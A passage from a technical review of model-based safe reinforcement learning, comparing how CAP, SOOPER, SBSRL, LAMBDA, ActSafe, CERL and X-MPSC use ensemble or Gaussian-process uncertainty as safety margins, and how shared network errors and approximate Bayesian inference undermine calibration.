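### Letting violations set κ

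With no theorem to fix κ, Ma and colleagues let experience adjust it. After each episode, the agent compares the cost it actually incurred with the limit and updates

κ ← max( 0, κ + α (J_c − d) ),

where α is a learning rate. If d is 10, α is 0.1 and κ is 1, an episode with a cost of 12 raises κ to 1.2, and a following episode with a cost of 7 lowers it to 0.9. The idea comes from control engineering, where a controller adjusts an input, such as the power of a heater, according to the gap between a measurement and its target. Here κ is the input and the policy's true cost is the measurement.

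Adjusting κ from the measured cost makes the method much easier to use, because nobody has to guess the right κ for each task. But the rule has built-in weaknesses as a safety mechanism. The agent raises κ only after a violation, when the measured cost has exceeded the limit. It lowers κ whenever the cost is below the limit, which moves the next policy closer to the limit. The measured cost also comes from the last policy, while the new κ applies to the next one, which may visit other states. Finally, κ is one number for the whole environment, so raising it adds almost nothing to the predicted cost where u is close to zero and makes the agent more cautious everywhere else.

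On the grid, the program can calculate a policy's expected cost exactly, but on the larger tasks Ma and colleagues estimate it from a single episode. κ therefore falls if that episode's cost happens to be low and rises if it happens to be high.

### Results on the grid

Ma and colleagues generated 100 random grids and trained 30 successive policies on each. With no penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies broke the constraint. Fixed κ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 reduced this to 6.0, 2.2 and 0.7. The adaptive version had no violations on any grid. Its average reward per step was 0.494, compared with 0.454 for κ = 0.1 and 0.50 with no penalty.

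For every fixed κ, the average cost across the 100 grids was below the limit from the second round on, but violations kept accumulating. The same κ was too small for some grids and needlessly large for others. Adjusting κ separately on each grid removed much of that variation.

Ma and colleagues present the zero as support for their theorem, but the program that achieved it used κ/√n with a κ that did not come from the theorem. The program started κ at 10 and halved it until the padded problem had a solution, so the resulting value depended on which penalties left some policy available, not on the model's error. The feedback rule then set κ, with access to exact costs. The result is good evidence for the feedback rule on small problems but hardly tests the theorem.

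The count of zero violations also seems inconsistent with a remark in the paper's appendix. In the first round, CAP's average return was higher than that of the best policy satisfying the constraint, and Ma and colleagues explain that the first policy may violate the constraint. Only an unsafe policy can earn a higher return than the best safe one, so some of the first policies must have broken the constraint, and the count presumably leaves them out.

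### Results on HalfCheetah and Car-Racing

The neural experiments used HalfCheetah with a speed limit and Car-Racing, the no-skid driving game. An episode counts as a violation if its total cost exceeds the limit. The table lists the return and cost at the end of training and the violations throughout training.

| κ | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost (limit 152) | Violations in 100 episodes | Car-Racing return | Car-Racing cost (limit 0) | Violations in 200 episodes |
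|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 111.5 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |

On HalfCheetah, 80 of 100 episodes exceeded the speed limit without a penalty. With the adaptive penalty, fewer than 2 did, though it reduced return modestly. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that learns without a model of the environment, needed ten times as many steps to reach a similar return and cost, and it violated the constraint in 108 of its 1,000 episodes.

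The fixed value κ = 1 led to fewer violations than the adaptive version on both tasks, although Ma and colleagues write that the adaptive version "incurs much fewer violations during training" than the fixed values. On HalfCheetah, κ = 1 had no violations and still earned three quarters of the adaptive version's return. On Car-Racing, it had a third as many violations, but its return of 6.2 was not far above the 3.9 of an agent acting at random, so it had barely learned to drive. The adaptive rule gives a good compromise between return and violations without a search over κ, but a designer who cared most about violations would have preferred κ = 1.

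In Car-Racing, the feedback rule can only raise κ, because the limit d is 0 and costs are never negative, so J_c − d is never negative. κ starts at 0.1, and the optimizer tends to change it by about the learning rate, 0.01, at each update, so κ would need around 90 episodes to reach 1. This slow rise may be why the adaptive version had three times as many violations as a fixed κ of 1. The adaptive version's average cost was still 0.4 at the end of training, so it had not fully learned to avoid skidding.

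It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from u being an uncertainty estimate. On HalfCheetah, the cost is the robot's speed and the reward also rises with speed, so a penalty that slows the robot will bring it under the limit, whether or not the penalty is larger where the model is wrong. Replacing u with a constant, as Kahn and colleagues did with their uncertainty term, would have separated the two explanations, but the comparisons in the CAP paper only change κ or drop the constraint.

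### A cautious policy to fall back on

SOOPER, a related method that Wendl and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026, keeps the padded cost but uses it differently. The agent starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, that satisfies the constraint but performs poorly. It tries to improve on this policy and returns to it when the budget is at risk.

Before each action, the agent adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, and a penalty for uncertainty in that prediction. If the total reaches the limit d, the cautious policy takes over for the rest of the episode. Suppose d is 10, the cost so far is 6, and the predicted remaining cost is 2.5 (ignoring discounting). A penalty of 1 gives a total of 9.5, so the agent takes the action, while a penalty of 2 gives 10.5, so the cautious policy takes over. The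 penalty therefore affects when the switch happens, and if it is too small, the cautious policy can take over too late to meet the limit.

The cost estimate has the same form as CAP's. The agent simulates the cautious policy in the learned model and adds λ‖σ_n(s, a)‖ to the cost of every step, where σ_n is the model's uncertainty about each coordinate of the next state and ‖σ_n‖ is its overall size.

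For the safety proof, Wendl and colleagues assume that the model is "well-calibrated", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within β_n σ_n of the model's prediction at every state and action and in every episode. This uniform coverage is a much stronger condition than calibration in the usual sense, which requires only that 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time. A Gaussian process can meet the definition through the bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan, so the proof assumes a known kernel and a known norm bound B.

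The proof also requires the cautious policy's expected future cost from every state to be no higher than that of the best policy satisfying the constraint. A policy that drives safely from the starting line may not meet this condition if the agent gives it control when the car is already moving fast towards an obstacle.

Given these assumptions, the theorem supplies a value for λ:

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m) β / σ_noise.

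Here m is the number of state coordinates, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the environment's noise, and C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum kernel value. If C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, σ_noise = 0.1 and β = 2.56, as in the earlier Gaussian process example, then λ is about 7,600. With this discount factor, a total cost limit of 10 amounts to 0.1 per step, so the penalty alone would reach the limit unless the average ‖σ_n‖ were below 0.000013. As with CAP, a designer who followed the theorem exactly would rarely let the agent leave the cautious policy.

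### How the neural version meets the assumption

The neural version of SOOPER replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble and takes σ_n to be the standard deviation across its members' predictions. This measures actual disagreement between the members, so it matches the theory better than CAP's predicted noise, but it still has no proven error bound. Wendl and colleagues write that they found the estimates reliable in practice and refer to their experiments. Those experiments measure rewards and costs, but not how often the true next state falls inside the ensemble's band.

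On five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policies under altered physics and then let the agents learn under the true physics. They estimated costs from batches of 128 runs and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER was the only method to stay within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On tasks where a competitor also stayed within the limit, SOOPER earned at least as much reward. It also stayed within the limit on a task where the agent had to balance a pole using only camera images.

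The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while meeting the constraint throughout, again over five seeds. It also met the constraint in a second version, where the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

These outcomes depend on the cautious policy as well as the ensemble. If that policy usually incurs a cost of 4 against a limit of 10, the agent can underestimate the remaining cost considerably and still finish under the limit, so an ensemble band that is much too narrow would go unnoticed. Two of the ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of the method, fit this reading. When Wendl and colleagues combined the fallback rule with CRPO, an existing algorithm for constrained problems that has no safety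 guarantee during learning, the agent also learned safely, though more slowly and with lower rewards. SOOPER still met the constraint when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, which violates the proof's assumption about noise. They attribute this to a sufficiently conservative cautious policy.

The ensemble still affects when the agent turns back. On a cart-pole task, in which a cart swings up a pole and must stay within a marked range, larger values of λ made the agent satisfy the constraint consistently without much loss of performance, while smaller values gave higher rewards. So someone has to choose λ by trial, as with κ.

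SOOPER also uses σ_n as a bonus. While planning in the model, the agent earns extra reward for visiting states where the ensemble's networks disagree, so that it collects data there and can later move further from the cautious policy. Where the networks share an error, σ_n is small, so the margin is too small and the agent gets almost no bonus for collecting the data that would correct the error.

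## Requiring safety under every sampled model

A designer can also get a safety margin without adding a penalty. The agent samples several complete models of the environment, simulates a policy in each, and accepts the policy only if its predicted cost is within the limit in all of them. The margin is the gap between the average and highest predicted costs.

The five predicted costs in the earlier example ran from 9.1 to 9.9, with a mean of 9.5 and a spread of about 0.28. The margin is therefore 0.4, which a penalty with κ = 1.4 would also give. The highest of five differing numbers always lies between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations above their mean, so requiring safety in all five models amounts to using a κ between 0.5 and 2, depending on how the five predictions are spread out.

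### A finite set of candidate dynamics

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which Luca Vignola and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in May 2026, proves a safety guarantee for this approach. The proof starts from the Gaussian process bound, which says that the true dynamics lie within β_n σ_n of the prediction μ_n. A fully cautious agent would calculate the highest cost under any dynamics inside that band, but there are infinitely many candidates and the calculation is intractable. The paper's algorithm, SBSRL, checks a finite number of them:

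1. Before the first episode, the agent draws M functions from the Gaussian process prior. Each function gives a next state for every state and action, so it is a complete candidate for the dynamics.
2. In each episode, the agent updates the Gaussian process and clips every candidate to the band. If a candidate predicts a position of 1.4 where the band runs from 0.9 to 1.2, the prediction becomes 1.2.
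3. The agent looks for policies whose predicted cost is at most d − Δ_ζ in all M candidates, where Δ_ζ is an extra tightening. The policy must also pass through enough uncertain states to yield useful data. Among the policies that qualify, the agent picks the one with the highest reward under the mean prediction μ_n.
4. The agent runs the policy for one episode, adds the data and repeats. When no policy meets both requirements, it drops the one about uncertain states and returns the best policy that meets the cost constraint.

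Clipping cannot increase a candidate's error as long as the true position is inside the band. If the true position is 1.1, clipping 1.4 to 1.2 reduces the error from 0.3 to 0.1.

### How many samples the proof needs

The proof requires at least one candidate model to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics, in each coordinate, at every state and action. It doesn't require knowing which candidate that is, because the policy has to be safe in all of them.

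If a single draw is close enough with probability at least p, then M independent draws all miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M. To keep this below δ, the agent needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), where p = exp( −m (B²/2 + φ(ζ)) ).

Here m is the number of state coordinates, and B bounds the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean, which may come from a simulator. The term exp(−φ(ζ)) is the small-ball probability, the chance that one coordinate of a random draw stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere. The term B²/2 accounts for the distance between the prior mean and the true dynamics. The factor m appears because every coordinate must be close in the same draw.

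With B = 2, δ = 0.01, two state coordinates and a small-ball probability of 1%, p is about 0.0000018, and the bound requires 2.5 million samples. With four coordinates, it requires 1.4 trillion. A better simulator that halves B to 1 reduces the requirement for two coordinates to about 125,000. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

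### The extra tightening and the safety theorem

Even the close candidate differs slightly from the true dynamics, so its predicted cost may be too low. The extra tightening covers this gap:

Δ_ζ = ζ √m × T² C_max / σ_noise,

where T is the number of steps in an episode, C_max the largest cost per step and σ_noise the standard deviation of the environment's noise. In one step, the candidate's next state is off by at most ζ√m. The noise already blurs the next state, so an error of this size changes the expected remaining cost by at most a fraction ζ√m / σ_noise of its maximum, T × C_max. Adding up the T steps of an episode gives the second factor of T.

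With T = 100, C_max = 1, σ_noise = 0.1 and two coordinates, Δ_ζ is about 141,000 × ζ. A designer who wants to lower the cost limit by only 1 needs a ζ of about 0.000007. A random function with typical values around 1 almost never stays that close to its mean everywhere, so the small-ball probability would be far below the 1% assumed above, and M would be far above 2.5 million. A larger ζ requires fewer samples but lowers the cost limit more.

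By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that passes the test in any episode has a true expected cost of at most d. One δ covers the chance that none of the draws is close to the true dynamics. The other covers the chance that the true dynamics leave the Gaussian process band, in which case clipping could make the close candidate less accurate. The coverage is uniform, meaning that the same candidate is close at every state and action, so the guarantee holds for whichever policy the optimizer picks. It limits only the average cost, so a single run may still exceed d.

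Vignola and colleagues contrast their result with scenario optimization, an older method in control engineering that also enforces a constraint on random samples. Scenario optimization guarantees that the chosen decision will rarely violate the constraint on new samples from the same distribution. It does not guarantee that the constraint holds for one particular robot, whose dynamics are not a sample from that distribution. The SBSRL theorem covers any fixed dynamics that satisfy the assumed norm bound, which is why it needs so many samples.

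The theorem also assumes that the agent starts with a policy that stays below the limit, with room for Δ_ζ, under every dynamics function that B allows before any data arrive. If B is 2 and the kernel's starting standard deviation is 1, each coordinate of the next state could be anywhere within 2 of the simulator's prediction. This condition is hard to meet unless the simulator is already accurate.

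### Thirty samples on the pendulum and cart-pole

The Gaussian process experiments used 30 samples. Vignola and colleagues chose this number to match the computation of an earlier method rather than deriving it from the lemma, and they judged by experiment how much tightening was enough. With B = 2 and two state coordinates, the lemma can guarantee no more than a 43% chance of a close candidate among 30 draws, however large ζ is.

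One task was to swing up a pendulum under a limit on its angular speed, and the other was to swing up a pole on a cart under a limit on the cart's position. Over five random seeds, SBSRL met the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the mean prediction violated it in both tasks.

The main version of these experiments also departs from the theorem by drawing a new error from the Gaussian process at every step, instead of following one candidate function through a whole run. This is faster to compute, but the errors can then partly cancel out. Suppose the model understates a drift by one standard deviation at each of 25 steps, and the errors add up. The true drift is then 25 single-step standard deviations larger than predicted. If a simulation draws the 25 errors independently, their sum has a standard deviation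 of only 5 in the same units. The largest of 30 such sums averages about 10, so all 30 simulations would probably miss the true outcome.

Vignola and colleagues compared this shortcut with two versions that follow whole functions, the one from the theorem and one that redraws the functions after each episode. The version that redraws them had small violations on the cart-pole. The shortcut and the theorem's version had none on either task, so the cancellation did no visible harm on these two small problems.

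### Five neural networks

A Gaussian process becomes too slow for large data sets because its computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. For larger problems, SBSRL uses five neural networks, each simulating its own runs. A single cost critic takes the network's index as an extra input and estimates the cost under each network, and the policy must keep all five estimates within the limit. An error in this shared critic can affect all five estimates.

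Vignola and colleagues call this version "an empirical heuristic" that the theorems do not cover. In particular, nothing guarantees that even one of the five networks is close to the true dynamics.

The experiments with SBSRL used five simulated tasks, including a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a race car. The agents first trained on recorded data from a mediocre and possibly unsafe policy, then continued learning in the environment. Each task had 25 runs, with five seeds for each of five separate rounds of initial training. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A version that averaged the cost estimates earned similar rewards but stayed within the limit less consistently.

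On the cart-pole, five networks were enough to stay safe. Larger ensembles kept the cost further below the limit and performed slightly worse.

The last test used the real race car and the tyre obstacles from the SOOPER experiments. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. The networks started with 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but slow policy, about seven minutes of driving at 60 measurements per second. Over 75 further episodes with each of three seeds, SBSRL improved on the original policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit. The version that averaged the estimates had higher costs during training.

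The comparisons with the mean show that these agents needed a margin. As with CAP, the experiments didn't include a constant margin for comparison, so they don't show that disagreement between the models puts the margin in the right places.

### What five members can promise

The best case for five networks is that the truth behaves like a sixth. Suppose that the true cost of a policy and the M predicted costs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the M + 1 numbers is equally likely. Each number then has the same chance of being the highest, so the true cost exceeds all the predictions with probability

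1 / (M + 1).

For five networks this is 1/6, or about 17%. It falls to 5% with 19 networks and to 1% with 99. The 30 samples in the Gaussian process experiments would give 3.2%.

If the highest predicted cost equals the limit, any true cost above that prediction violates the constraint. An optimizer tends to push the policy to this point when accepting more cost increases reward. If the highest prediction is well below the limit, the true cost can exceed it without violating the constraint, which is one way SBSRL could avoid violations with only five networks.

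Adding networks widens the margin slowly. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 19 is 1.84 above. Almost four times the computation therefore widens the margin by about 60%.

The rule needs far fewer samples than the SBSRL lemma because its guarantee is much weaker. It gives only pointwise coverage, and it assumes that the true environment is random in the same way as the samples. That assumption would hold if the environment were drawn from the prior and the samples from the exact posterior.

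Trained networks do not meet these conditions. Their differences reflect the training procedure rather than the range of environments a robot might face. Training also pushes each network toward a good fit, whereas posterior sampling should draw each explanation in proportion to its probability. The environment generated the data that all the networks learned from and is not another output of training.

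The networks can also share errors, as the five trained only on dry floors do. The true cost might then exceed all five predictions every time the robot reaches ice, instead of one time in six, so 1/6 is not an upper limit on the risk of a real ensemble. If the networks all overestimate the cost, the true cost might never exceed their predictions.

### Bayesian world models

LAMBDA, a 2022 agent by As and colleagues that learns from camera images, uses a similar rule. It simulates the policy for 15 steps in each of five models drawn with SWAG and takes the highest of the five cost estimates. It also takes the highest of the five reward estimates, so it is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward. The two estimates may come from different models.

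As and colleagues assume that the true dynamics belong to the set of plausible models and do not prove a safety theorem. Even if the assumption holds, five models sampled from a large set may include neither one close to the true dynamics nor one with a higher cost.

They tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. It was the only method in their comparison to end training within the cost limit of 25 on all six. The paper also reports the average cost per step during training. Episodes have 1,000 steps, so this figure must be multiplied by 1,000 to compare it with the limit.

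| Task | Cost per episode after training | Average cost per 1,000 steps during training |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46 |

The average cost during training exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. The exception was PointPush1, the only task that LAMBDA failed to learn. As et al. leave safety during learning as an open question.

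Averaging the five models instead of taking the highest estimates produced policies that were less safe and earned lower rewards. But averaging removed both the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost, so the experiment cannot show how much of the safety came from the worst-case rule.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) introduces CERL, an agent that applies the same idea and is designed to stay safe during learning. CERL replaces SWAG with an ensemble and evaluates the policy under the ensemble's most pessimistic member. Its log-barrier optimizer adds a term to the objective that becomes very large as the predicted cost approaches the limit. On three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, CERL stayed within the limit throughout training, while LAMBDA took about 1.5 million of the 5 million steps to get within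 it.

The authors believe the optimizer was crucial. The barrier keeps the policy away from the limit even when all the models agree, providing a separate margin. They write that it is hard to verify whether the true model is in the plausible set, and that they cannot realistically satisfy the optimizer's assumptions. They think this makes a theoretical guarantee of safe exploration practically impossible in general.

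### The worst case in ActSafe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves a safety theorem, but for an algorithm that is difficult to implement. In the theorem, the agent knows a Gaussian process band that contains the true dynamics and calculates each policy's highest cost over all the functions in that band. It starts with a set of safe policies and adds a new one only if it is similar enough to a policy whose worst-case cost is far enough below the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs meets the constraint.

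For the pendulum and cart-pole, As and colleagues used what they call a heuristic, which simulates a finite number of random trajectories from the Gaussian process and takes the highest cost among them. It draws each step's error independently, a shortcut that SBSRL later adopted. Over ten learning episodes, ActSafe never exceeded the cost limit, while a version that used only the mean prediction was unsafe. However, ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward.

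For camera images, ActSafe uses a tuned penalty for ensemble disagreement, like SOOPER's, instead of searching for a worst case. The agent first collects 200,000 steps of data (200 episodes), and violations during this warm-up do not count. According to As and colleagues, the warm-up is needed because a network with random starting weights cannot keep an agent safe without prior knowledge. After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA on the Safety Gym tasks, but slightly lower rewards.

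Another experiment supports their view of the optimizer. They gave ActSafe the Lagrangian optimizer from LAMBDA, which increases the penalty for violations when the predicted cost is above the limit. With the same warm-up data, this version did not stay safe throughout learning. Much of the safety measured in these papers may therefore come from how the optimizer approaches the limit, as well as from how the models represent uncertainty.

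### Checking every step of a plan

In the planner of Liu and colleagues, every network in the ensemble predicts its own path for a sequence of actions, and the planner adds up the highest predicted cost at each step. If one network predicts a single collision at step 3 and another predicts a single collision at step 7, the planner counts two. This sum is never lower than the highest total cost predicted by any single network, so the rule is at least as cautious as limiting that total. When the limit is zero, the two rules accept the same plans, because both require every network to predict no collisions at any step.

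The networks only predict the robot's path, and a single learned classifier labels all the predicted paths as safe or unsafe. If the classifier labels a hazard as safe, disagreement among the networks about the path cannot correct the mistake. The planner also has no safe fallback. When none of the sampled plans passes, it searches among those with the lowest predicted cost and executes the best one it finds.

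Liu and colleagues give no safety proof for the planner. They report near-zero constraint violation rates in Safety Gym, and many fewer violations than the methods they compared it with.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) also check the space around each predicted path. Their method, X-MPSC, trains five networks that each predict the next state and its noise. It uses each network's predictions to build a tube, which is a chain of ellipsoids that should contain the robot's future states. When a learning agent proposes an action, X-MPSC searches for the nearest action for which all five tubes stay inside the permitted region and end in a set of states that it treats as safe. If it finds none, the robot continues with the last plan that passed.

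Gronauer and colleagues argue by induction that this keeps the robot safe. At each step, either a new plan passes or the rest of the old one leads back to the safe set, where a backup controller can take over. The argument assumes that the tubes contain the robot's real path, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption because the networks can be accurate only where they have data. The method provides no way to prove this assumption, which takes the place of the certified error bound.

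The tubes are also narrow, because the formula places the edge of the first ellipsoid one predicted standard deviation from its centre. If the noise were Gaussian with that standard deviation, a plan that just passed the check at a wall would have a 16% chance of crossing the wall on the next step. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that disturbances are bounded and that the tubes contain their effects.

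In simulations of a pendulum, a cart-pole, a robot arm and a drone, X-MPSC violated the constraints less often than most of the methods it was compared with. The method started with 8,000 recorded steps from a safe controller, less than three minutes of experience. Gronauer and colleagues found that larger ensembles led to fewer violations on the pendulum, averaged over 54 combinations of settings.

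Adding a simple physics model to all five networks had a greater effect. Although the model's parameters were 20% off, it reduced violations roughly tenfold, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone. Since every network received the same model, the improvement probably came from more accurate predictions rather than more varied ones.

Requiring every tube to pass can also leave the robot without an approved action. If one network makes a bad prediction, its tube must still pass, even when the other four networks are right. The search for a plan failed in at most 2% of time steps on most tasks, but about 39% in the worst case on the robot arm. If the search fails several times in a row, the old plan runs out, and X-MPSC replaces the strict constraints with penalties.

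## Calibration inside and outside the training data

Padding a predicted cost and requiring safety in every sampled model both assume that the spread of the networks' predictions is about as large as their error. Engineers usually test this by checking calibration, which means collecting many predictions with 95% intervals and counting how often the true value falls inside. The result is an average over the test inputs, and a new policy can change which inputs the robot encounters.

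### Average coverage and coverage where it matters

Suppose a delivery robot spends 98% of its time on dry floor and 2% on ice. Its model's 95% intervals for stopping distance contain the true value 96.9% of the time on dry floor and never on ice. Overall coverage is 0.98 × 96.9%, or 95%, so the model is calibrated on average, and a test on a random sample of past data would not reveal the problem. If a new policy takes a shortcut across the yard and spends 30% of its time on ice, coverage drops to 68%, although the model has not changed. If the collisions happen on ice, coverage was already zero under the old policy in the states that matter for safety.

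Calibration at a given input, the pointwise coverage described earlier, is a stronger requirement. The interval at that input must contain the true value for 95% of the data sets the robot might have collected. The robot has only one data set, with few or no measurements at most inputs, so nobody can check this directly without further assumptions.

Coverage can be checked across rare dangerous states as a group, but telling 95% coverage from 85% takes about 100 visits to them. A robot that enters such states once in a thousand steps would need about 100,000 steps, and each visit would expose it to the danger.

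*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) studied a common approximation that is too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. The usual test splits of a popular collection of regression data sets did not adequately test for this overconfidence.

### Errors that the networks share

Let C be the true cost of a plan, C_i the prediction of network i, and C̄ the mean of all M predictions. Each network's error has two parts:

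C_i − C = (C̄ − C) + (C_i − C̄).

The part C̄ − C is the same for every network. The part C_i − C̄ is the network's own departure from the mean. These departures add up to zero, so squaring both sides and averaging over the networks gives

average of (C_i − C)² = (C̄ − C)² + spread².

Ensemble spread measures only the last term. If all the predictions fell by 3, the shared error would change by 3 and the spread would stay the same.

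If the true cost is 12, the five earlier predictions of 9.1, 9.3, 9.5, 9.7 and 9.9 are all too low by at least 2.1. Their average squared error is 6.33, of which 6.25 comes from the error the networks share and 0.08 from their disagreement. With κ = 1, the padded cost is 9.8, which is below the limit of 10, so the agent executes the plan. Covering the error would require a κ of about 9.

How often this happens depends on how strongly the networks' errors are correlated. Suppose each error averages zero and has variance σ², and any two networks' errors have correlation ρ. Then, on average,

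spread² = σ² (1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M, and (C̄ − C)² = σ² (1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M.

For five networks, these formulas give the following typical sizes (root mean squares):

| Correlation ρ | Spread | Error of the mean | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89σ | 0.45σ | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.63σ | 0.77σ | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.28σ | 0.96σ | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.09σ | 1.00σ | 11 |

Adding networks hardly helps when the correlation is high. At ρ = 0.9, going from 5 networks to 100 lowers the ratio only from 3.4 to 3.0.

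*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the same formula for the spread in panels of AI judges that score answers. It concludes that an error all the judges share cannot be detected from their scores without an outside reference or further assumptions. For a robot, that reference is a measurement in the states where the error occurs.

The networks in an ensemble are likely to make correlated errors because they learn from largely the same data and usually share an architecture. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated networks give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. It adds that only testing can show whether the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

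A shared error does less harm when the question is which of two plans is better. If every network underestimates both plans by 2.5, the estimated difference between them is still correct. *Wrong Together* (2026) found this pattern in AI models that simulate human users, where disagreement identified wrong estimates better for contrasts than for absolute levels. Measuring the bias on each question in seven countries and subtracting it from the estimates for other countries reduced the average error there from 0.194 to 0.129. A safety constraint compares a level with a fixed limit, so the shared error does not cancel, and an agent that ranks all its plans correctly can still execute an unsafe one.

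### What an exact posterior would give

A Bayesian neural network could in principle account for shared errors. Its posterior includes every weight setting that fits the data, and some of these settings predict good grip on ice while others predict poor grip. If the true environment were a random draw from the prior and the noise model were correct, a 95% interval from the exact posterior would contain the truth with 95% probability at every input, however far from the data.

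That probability is an average over environments drawn from the prior, but a robot operates in only one environment. Where there are no data, the prior largely determines the answer, and priors on network weights rarely come from knowledge of the robot. A common default gives every weight an independent normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this default gives outputs a standard deviation of about 1,000, on data scaled to a typical size of 1.

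Even with a sensible prior, the computation can lose the uncertainty that the exact posterior would have.

### Gaps between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues studied two approximations that need little computation. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent bell curve to each weight. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units when making predictions and treats the resulting variation as uncertainty. Suppose a robot has driven slowly and fast but never at medium speed. Its uncertainty should rise at medium speed, but Foong and colleagues proved that these approximations can prevent that rise in networks with one hidden layer.

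The proof is simplest for dropout. The network's output is

f(x) = Σ w_i max(0, a_i(x)) + b,

where a_i(x) is a linear function of the input and only the output weights w_i and the offset b are random. Since they vary independently, their variances add:

Var f(x) = Σ Var(w_i) max(0, a_i(x))² + Var(b).

Along any line through the input space, each term in the sum is zero on one side of a point and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such curves is convex, so its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both low and high speed, it is at most 0.1 at medium speed.

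The result for mean-field inference is slightly weaker. On certain lines, including those through the centre of the input space, the variance in the gap is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. In the example, this allows a standard deviation of up to 0.14. Changing the prior or the optimizer does not remove these limits.

On data in two clusters, Foong and colleagues compared both approximations with the exact posterior, which they estimated using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow sampling method that Wicker and colleagues also used. The sampled posterior was much less certain in the gap than at the clusters, while both approximations were as confident in the gap as near the data. Correlations between weights can keep the variance low at the clusters and high between them, but the approximations discard those correlations.

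Foong and colleagues proved that deeper networks can avoid the limit in theory, since with two hidden layers both approximations can reproduce any continuous mean and variance curves. In practice, training did not find these solutions. Between the clusters, the standard deviation was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not fix it. When Foong and colleagues started training from weights that gave the right uncertainty, training removed it, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

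The missing uncertainty also affects which data an agent collects. In another test, which used measurements with 14 input variables, the model selected the data point with the highest predicted variance at each of 50 steps. With exact inference in an infinitely wide network, the final error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choices. With a one-layer mean-field network, it was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choices and about 1 for always predicting zero. The mean-field network never selected data from the clusters in the middle. SOOPER's exploration bonus, which rewards visits to uncertain states, would be just as misdirected if its uncertainty estimate had this flaw.

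### Weights that the data never constrained

Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a more accurate posterior can also make predictions worse under covariate shift, where the inputs come from a different distribution but the relation between input and output stays the same. Their Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than one trained in the usual way on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

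A robot trained only on flat floors illustrates the cause. Its tilt sensor always read zero, so the training data contain no information about the weights that multiply the reading, and their posterior equals their prior. When the robot first meets a slope, the network multiplies the reading by random weights drawn from that prior, which disturbs the prediction. Ordinary training pushes unused weights toward zero, so the network ignores the tilt. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever some combination of inputs never varies in the training data.

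These results measure accuracy, not whether the intervals were too narrow. The extra variance on a slope is useful for a safety margin, but the prior determines its size. Suppose the amount each degree of tilt adds to the predicted cost has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. On a 10-degree slope, the posterior standard deviation from this source is 1. If each degree really adds 0.5, the true cost is 5 higher, or five standard deviations.

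Izmailov and colleagues improved accuracy with a new prior that keeps weights small in directions the training data don't cover. The same prior would reduce the variance on the first slope, so it could make the margin worse even while improving the prediction.

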